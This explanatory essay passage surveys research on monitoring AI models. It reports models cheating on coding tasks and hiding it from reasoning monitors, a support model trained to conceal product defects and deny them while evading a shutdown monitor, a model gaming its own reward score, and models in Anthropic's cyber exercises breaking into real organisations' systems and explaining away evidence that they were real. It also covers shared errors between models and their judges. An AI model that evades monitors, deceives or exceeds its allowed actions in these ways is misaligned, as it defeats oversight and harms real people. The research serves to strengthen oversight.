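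*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards can make reasoning easier to monitor, even when no one aims for that. This may be compatible with findings that training makes reasoning harder to monitor, since reasoning about the task is a good guide to the answer only when the reward matches the task.

### Repairing the link between reasoning and answer

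Anwar and colleagues tried rewarding the model for reasoning that makes its answer predictable. For each answer, their program calculates the answer's probability given its own reasoning, and compares this with the answer's average probability given the reasoning from each attempt at the same question. If these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the score is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, before an adjustment for length. If the answer is equally probable given any attempt's reasoning, the score is zero. The score doesn't use the monitor's verdicts, so it doesn't reveal to the model what the monitor detects.

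With this extra reward, the coding model stopped cheating during training and the maths model never started, even though the monitor's verdicts were still part of the reward. In the Lean task, cheating fell but did not disappear. The score itself can also be gamed. In a separate test, the team told a larger model how the scoring worked, and it occasionally wrote remarks such as "That yields high MI" (MI is mutual information, which the score estimates). A judging model found deliberate gaming in about 1 percent of the larger model's answers.

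In a later paper, *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) tested whether developers can repair a model that has already learned to evade its monitor. They started with a coding model that had done so and trained it on a version of the same score. The first three rows of the table are their results, and the last two follow from them.

| | Evasive model | After the repair |
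|---|---|---|
| Answers that cheated | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Cheating answers the monitor flagged | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Other answers the monitor flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Chance that an answer cheated, given an alarm | 75% | 78% |
| Chance that an answer cheated, given no alarm | 86% | 19% |

On the evasive model, the monitor flagged cheats less often than it flagged other answers, so an alarm lowered the chance that the answer was a cheat. After the repair, an alarm raised that chance from 27 to 78 percent. The monitor still missed more than 60 percent of the remaining cheats, so most of the gain in safety came from the model cheating less. Rewarding longer reasoning, of about the same length as after the repair, raised the share of cheats flagged to only 3.9 percent.

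The repair shows that lost monitorability can sometimes be restored. The evasive model was a deliberately bad case, though, and Anwar and colleagues say further work is needed to establish whether the repair holds up under more training or determined attempts at evasion.

### Keeping one monitor out of training

A common proposal is to train with one monitor and keep another out of training. If the model learns to fool the first, the second can still reveal it. The hidden test in the coding experiment was the second kind of monitor. It worked because it ran the program, so the model could not pass it by writing better reasoning. A second model reading the same misleading reasoning would have been much weaker protection.

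The separation can also break by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several incidents in which Anthropic unintentionally exposed its models' reasoning to training pressure. Redwood warns that if developers use such a model's reasoning to start training its successor, the successor could partly inherit habits learned under that pressure. Redwood also notes that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on monitoring reasoning, and does not consider the incidents typical of the company's safety work.

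A model can learn to evade a monitor from text that describes it. Anwar and colleagues reproduced an experiment in which a customer-support model was trained on documents that taught it to conceal product defects and described a monitor that would have it shut down if its reasoning revealed the concealment. The documents contained no examples of disguised reasoning, and no reward depended on the monitor. The model still denied defects in 56 percent of the relevant conversations, and the monitor caught only 40 percent of those denials. Developers who keep a monitor out of training should therefore also keep descriptions of it out of the training data.

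The hardest leak to close is the developers' own use of the results. If they train another version whenever a model fails the held-out monitor's check, they are doing what the retrying controller did to the statistical gate, even if they never put the monitor's verdicts into the reward. The controller's 20 independent attempts raised the gate's error rate from 5 percent to 64 percent.

As with that gate, a pass is also weaker evidence that a version is sound when sound versions are rare. If one version in 20 is sound, and the monitor passes every sound version and 5 percent of the unsound ones, about 49 percent of the versions that pass are unsound.

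Selecting versions exerts much weaker pressure than training on verdicts. Choosing one version out of 20 can convey at most log<sub>2</sub> 20, or about 4.3, bits of information about the monitor. The coding experiment used 1,500 training steps with 16 attempts per question, so the model received at least 24,000 verdicts. Selection can pick out a version that evades the monitor by chance, but it can't teach a model an elaborate way to do so. Developers who also adjust their training data after each failure pass on more information about the monitor each time.

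Developers can limit this leak as a gate limits retries, by fixing the number of checks in advance and making each one stricter. They can also reserve a final monitor for the release decision. Before retraining in response to an alarm from this monitor, they should use logs and test results to find out what the model did. Training until the alarm stops would make this monitor part of the selection too.

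Developers also need to know whether the held-out monitor still works on the new model, and a low number of alarms doesn't show that it does. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, proposes evaluations for tracking how well monitoring works, because they expect that changes in training methods, data or scale could make it less effective. One kind of test changes something that affects the model's behaviour and checks whether the monitor can detect the effect. It resembles the full test that HSE wants for a plant's safety valve, and developers would have to repeat it for every new version of the model.

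## Errors that AI models share with their monitors

A monitor that developers keep out of training can still miss an agent's mistakes if it makes the same ones. When a company has one language model check another, the two may have learned from similar data in similar ways, so cases that are hard for one can be hard for the other. Knight and Leveson found this kind of overlap in the failures of programs that students had written separately. Researchers can measure the overlap more easily in language models, because they can put the same questions to hundreds of them.

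### The same wrong answer

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. They used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face and the other, Helm, by Stanford University.

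| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, when both were wrong | 42% | 60% |
| The same, if models picked wrong answers at random | 13% | 33% |

Random picking is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Two people who had studied separately would probably also choose the same wrong answer more often than chance. A mistake in the answer key would also inflate the rate of agreement, because two models that both gave the right answer would count as sharing an error. The raw rate still matters for a monitor that checks an answer by working it out for itself. On Helm, when the monitor and the model it checks are both wrong, the monitor would accept about six in ten of the wrong answers.

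Kim and colleagues also looked at which pairs of models shared wrong answers most often. On Hugging Face, the rate was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same developer and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture, the underlying network design. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, while the rate was about 13.5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. By these estimates, two very accurate models from different developers have a higher rate of shared wrong answers than two average models from the same developer.

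A buyer can't always tell from the names which models are alike. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Some of the models then served as judges, with their own answers as the answer key for grading the others. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked shared mistakes as correct. They underrated more accurate models, because they marked correct answers as wrong on questions they had missed themselves. In a monitor, accepting a shared mistake is a missed hazard, and rejecting a correct answer is a false alarm.

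### Allowing for accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a similarity score that covers all the questions, not only the ones both models got wrong. They call it chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

*κ* = (*c*<sub>obs</sub> − *c*<sub>exp</sub>) / (1 − *c*<sub>exp</sub>)

Here *c*<sub>obs</sub> is how often the two models agree, calculated from the probability that each gives to every option, and *c*<sub>exp</sub> is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. A score of 0 means the models agree no more often than independent ones would, and the maximum is 1.

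Suppose two models each answer 80 percent of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right 64 percent of the time and both would pick the same wrong option about 1.3 percent of the time, so the agreement expected by chance, *c*<sub>exp</sub>, is about 0.653. If they agree on 75 percent of the questions, the score is 0.097 / 0.347, or about 0.28. Two models that were right half the time and agreed on 75 percent of the questions would score about 0.63, because chance would produce much less agreement between them.

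The team then had nine judging models grade other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the team adjusted for the graded model's accuracy. One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family passed 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers and 67 percent of a larger Meta model's. Yet the Meta model had been more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test, scoring 51 percent to the small Qwen model's 41 percent.

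Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared each with models from other developers in its group, and found that similarity rose with accuracy. Harder questions explained little of the trend, and the similarity score already allows for the agreement that comes from being right more often. These results all come from multiple-choice tests, and they don't prove that similarity causes generous grading, because nobody had made a model less similar without also changing its abilities.

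A more capable monitor makes fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them may be mistakes that the agent also makes.

### Fewer errors or more different ones

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, worked out how these two effects combine. They had pairs of models judge the same statements and counted "false agreement", in which both accept a statement that is false. If the models accept false statements at rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, then

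*P*(both accept) = *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + *ρ* √(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)) √(*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)).

This formula has the same form as Littlewood and Miller's for two programs, with the covariance written in terms of a correlation. In an invented example, two models each accept 20 percent of false statements.

| | Both accept a false statement |
|---|---|
| Both models err on 20%, *ρ* = 0.36 | 9.8% |
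| The same, with *ρ* reduced to 0.26 | 8.2% |
| *ρ* = 0.36, but one model errs on only 10% | 6.3% |

Halving one model's error rate helps about twice as much as making the pair less alike. The two correlations are measured averages from a test of 15 models with downloadable weights. In one version of the test, the average correlation was 0.36 for pairs within a model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. The rate of false agreement was nearly the same, at 9.8 percent within families and 8.9 percent across them. In a second version, it was 8.4 percent within families and 8.9 percent across them, so the mixed pairs did slightly worse.

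Both versions used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations instead of its text. When Gorbett and colleagues set the probe and text methods to accept the same share of statements, false agreement was 9.1 percent for probes and 13.3 percent for text. Almost all of the improvement came from the probes' higher accuracy, and their errors were at least as correlated as those of the text method. Comparing two probes exposed only about 40 percent of the more accurate one's mistakes, because both probes were wrong on the rest.

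Some shared errors can be found without knowing the correct answers. A monitor could ask both models whether 61 is smaller than 72, and then separately whether it is larger. If both models say yes both times, they must share an error, because only one of the answers can be right. Suppose both models wrongly say yes to one question in 10 out of 100 such pairs. In 6 of those pairs they also say yes to the other question, so the check reveals 6 shared errors. In the other 4 they wrongly say no to the other question, and the check misses the errors because their answers are consistent.

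In the tests, contradictions revealed 30 to 78 percent of the shared errors in the models' text, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes. The check works least well on models trained to be consistent, because training can remove the contradictions and leave the mistakes. The tests used fixed statements, but an agent's commands are harder to pair with opposites. Gorbett and colleagues also suggest that errors may overlap more when one model judges text that the other wrote.

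### Two kinds of judge, one set of mistakes

Another possible remedy is to build the monitor differently. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared two "decision models", Jev and the Decider, which give a probability for each permitted answer and write no text, with three fast, low-priced language models, which reason before they answer. All five were given the same 5,003 judgements to make about material such as chemistry answers, essays and chatbot replies, which people had also judged.

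The language models repeated 96.0 percent of the errors that Jev was most confident about. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, the figure would have been about 50 percent. For the Decider, the two figures were 86.5 and 48 percent.

This limits what a company can gain from a two-stage monitor, in which a cheap model decides the clear cases and passes doubtful ones to an expensive model. Even when Rao and Callison-Burch used the correct answers to set the cutoff between clear and doubtful cases, the best combination was only 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. More expensive language models did not improve on that. A two-stage monitor still saves money, because the language models cost between 16 and 357 times as much as the decision models.

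The two kinds of judge may be less different than they sound, because the Decider is itself an adapted language model. Some of the overlap in their errors may also come from missing information. On the graded scales, the models agreed with one another more than with the people, who may have followed unwritten scoring conventions. If so, the models made the same errors because none of them had been given the conventions, and a third kind of judge would have had the same problem.

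### When the monitor comes from the same family

A monitor from the agent's own family may not always favour the agent. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found no such favouritism in a test where a Qwen model wrote short accounts of conversations, some true and some altered to be false. Judges then had to pick the true account, using a description of another model's internal activity. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, a larger Qwen model scored 0.605 and a judge from another developer, DeepSeek, scored 0.615. Denamganaï concludes that a same-family judge "gains nothing from reading its own family's text". The Qwen model that wrote the accounts also did no better than the DeepSeek judge.

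This is useful but narrow evidence against an automatic bias. The same Qwen model also wrote the false accounts, so a general preference for Qwen's style would hardly have helped a judge tell them from the true ones. The test also didn't measure whether a judge overlooks mistakes that its own model family tends to make.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error in either the user's message or the model's own unfinished answer. Averaged over 14 models, the chance of reaching the right result was 64.5 percent lower when the error was in the model's own answer. The models were therefore able to correct many of the errors that they left uncorrected in their own answers. Adding the word "Wait" after the error closed most of the gap.

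This result seems encouraging for a monitor that is a separate copy of the agent's model, since the copy would read the agent's work as someone else's, but the copy may still be poor at spotting the agent's own misunderstandings. Tsui had planted the errors, so they were not necessarily ones the models would have made. When models read errors that they had made themselves and failed to correct, now presented as coming from outside, they caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent. The 14 models had also not been trained to reason at length, and models with that training write corrections much more often.

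### Why nine judges can count as two

If one monitor shares too many of the agent's errors, a company can add more and average their verdicts. How much this helps depends on the correlation between the monitors. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, set out the calculation for *n* judges whose errors each have the same variance *σ*² and an average correlation *ρ*. The variance of their average error is

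*σ*² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) / *n*.

With independent judges, *ρ* is zero and the variance is *σ*²/*n*. The effective number of judges is the number of independent ones that would give the same variance:

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

Five judges with a correlation of 0.5 therefore count as about 1.67 independent judges. As *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/*ρ*, so at that correlation no panel can count as more than two.

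| Judges | *ρ* = 0.2 | *ρ* = 0.39 | *ρ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 21 | 4.2 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| No limit | 5.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

The middle column is close to what *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured. Nine models from seven families judged how one sentence related to another, such as whether the first implied or contradicted the second. The right answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8 percent of the time. On two further sets of questions, the best single judge beat the panel by several percentage points.

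Unanimity was also less reassuring than it looks. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, while independent errors would have made that figure about 0.02 percent. A gate that opens only when every judge approves would seem very strict, but on this evidence it could still let through many of the mistakes that matter. (The sentences were ones that people also disagreed about. On the clearest examples, though, the nine judges still counted as only 2.67.)

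Kohli tried several fixes. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number to 1.93, because the best judges made their mistakes on the same hard examples. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy barely helped.

Model family made more difference in *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 AI judges to check product data for online shops. The correlation between judges was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding one with a new prompt. The 21 judges were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones, although together they beat every individual judge. A panel can therefore be worth having, but its size is a poor guide to its reliability.

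Disagreement between judges doesn't measure the error they share. Afrin and Shihab split each judge's error into a part that all the judges share and a part of its own. Only the judges' individual errors make them disagree, and averaging their scores reduces only those errors. If every judge scores a bad command three points too high, the scores are the same as if the command deserved three more points. Distinguishing the two cases requires evidence from outside the scores.

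Repeated attempts make this worse, because an agent that submits the best-scoring one may select the attempt that the judges jointly overrate most. Afrin and Shihab derive an upper limit for this effect that grows slowly, by about 40 percent when the number of attempts rises from 10 to 100. Lower correlation between the judges reduces the effect but does not remove the part caused by their shared errors.

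### Which remedies have evidence behind them

| Remedy | Measured effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Another developer's model | Gorbett and colleagues found a lower error correlation, but at most about one percentage point less false agreement | The models may still lack the same information |
| Different inputs | Kumar and colleagues raised judging models' balanced accuracy by about 0.2 by showing them the source document | Someone has to know which evidence matters |
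| A rule-based check | *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) reports a gain of over ten points, but only on close votes | It covers only what people can write as a rule |
| Human audit | Kohli estimates that ten people count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, against 2.2 to 2.5 for nine models | It is too slow for every action |

The evidence for using another developer's model seems contradictory, because He and Yu's panel for cloud agents approved far more unsafe changes once they removed the requirement for variety. The results may differ because He and Yu's comparison allowed several copies of one model on the panel, whereas Gorbett and colleagues always paired different models, even within a family. A company should avoid filling a panel with copies. Beyond that, it would usually do better to choose the most accurate monitor available than to reject one because of who made it.

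Giving the monitor evidence that the agent did not supply has stronger support than changing the model. It also helps when the agent's description of the situation is wrong, which changing the model cannot address.

How much a rule-based check helps depends on how a company uses it. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, seven language models voted on proposed solutions, and a separate verification procedure replaced one of them. Accuracy rose by more than ten percentage points on votes that had split four to three. When at least five judges agreed, the replacement changed nothing, because one vote cannot overturn such a majority. But most judges often agree on a shared error, and a rule can stop such an error only if it has a veto, like the fixed rules that He and Yu's gate applies before the panel votes. A veto also enforces every false alarm, so it suits precise rules, such as a ban on opening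 a database to the whole Internet.

People can supply the outside evidence that the judges' scores lack, but they need to review a random sample of the actions the monitor approved. Reviewing only flagged actions can't reveal shared errors, because the monitor doesn't flag an action when it makes the same error as the model. If 1 percent of approved actions are harmful, a sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one harmful action. If one in 10,000 is harmful, the same chance requires about 30,000 reviews, so human audit works well for finding common shared errors but badly for finding rare ones.

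Reviewers can find more errors per case by starting with the approved cases ranked most suspicious. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on statements that both models had accepted. Of the tenth it ranked most suspicious, 31 to 48 percent were false, compared with 5 to 18 percent of a random sample. The detector did much worse on kinds of data it had not seen. A more accurate probe, trained only to tell true statements from false ones, ranked the cases better than the detector did.

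### An exercise that was not a simulation

Some shared errors come from a single false statement, and correlations measured on test questions would not reveal them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which the company's models had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that everything around them was simulated and that they had no internet access. In fact they did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside partner that had built the exercises, and neither company knew. Some of the models broke into real organisations' systems.

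In July, Anthropic judged this closer to an operational failure than to misconduct by the models, which arguably had good reason to believe what they were told. It revised that view in September, after finding a fourth incident and studying the first three more closely. Anthropic now says the models tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. When researchers replayed one model's run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

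Anthropic then tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. New monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event caught all but the most serious one. In that case, the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the surroundings were simulated and nobody was being harmed. Separate monitors that can block actions while the model works caught such behaviour reliably. The cyberattack filters that accompany one of Anthropic's released models would also have caught it in the three incidents the company studied closely. Anthropic had run the exercises without such filters to measure what the models could do. These filters may have an advantage because they can recognise an attack without first determining whether the target is real.

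One of Anthropic's experiments separates the effect of the model from that of its inputs. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model individual results from the run, without the preceding context. The copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. They had the same training and weaknesses as the original, but they had not read hours of reasoning built on a false premise. A monitor from another developer that read all of it might have been persuaded too.

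In Littlewood and Rushby's terms, the false statement contributes to *C*, the chance that one misunderstanding makes both systems useless. Better or more varied judges reduce *C* very little if people give them all the same false statement as fact. But an engineer could easily have tested the claim about the internet before starting an exercise, by trying to reach an outside address from the machine the model would use. Anthropic lists checking every route to the internet among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.
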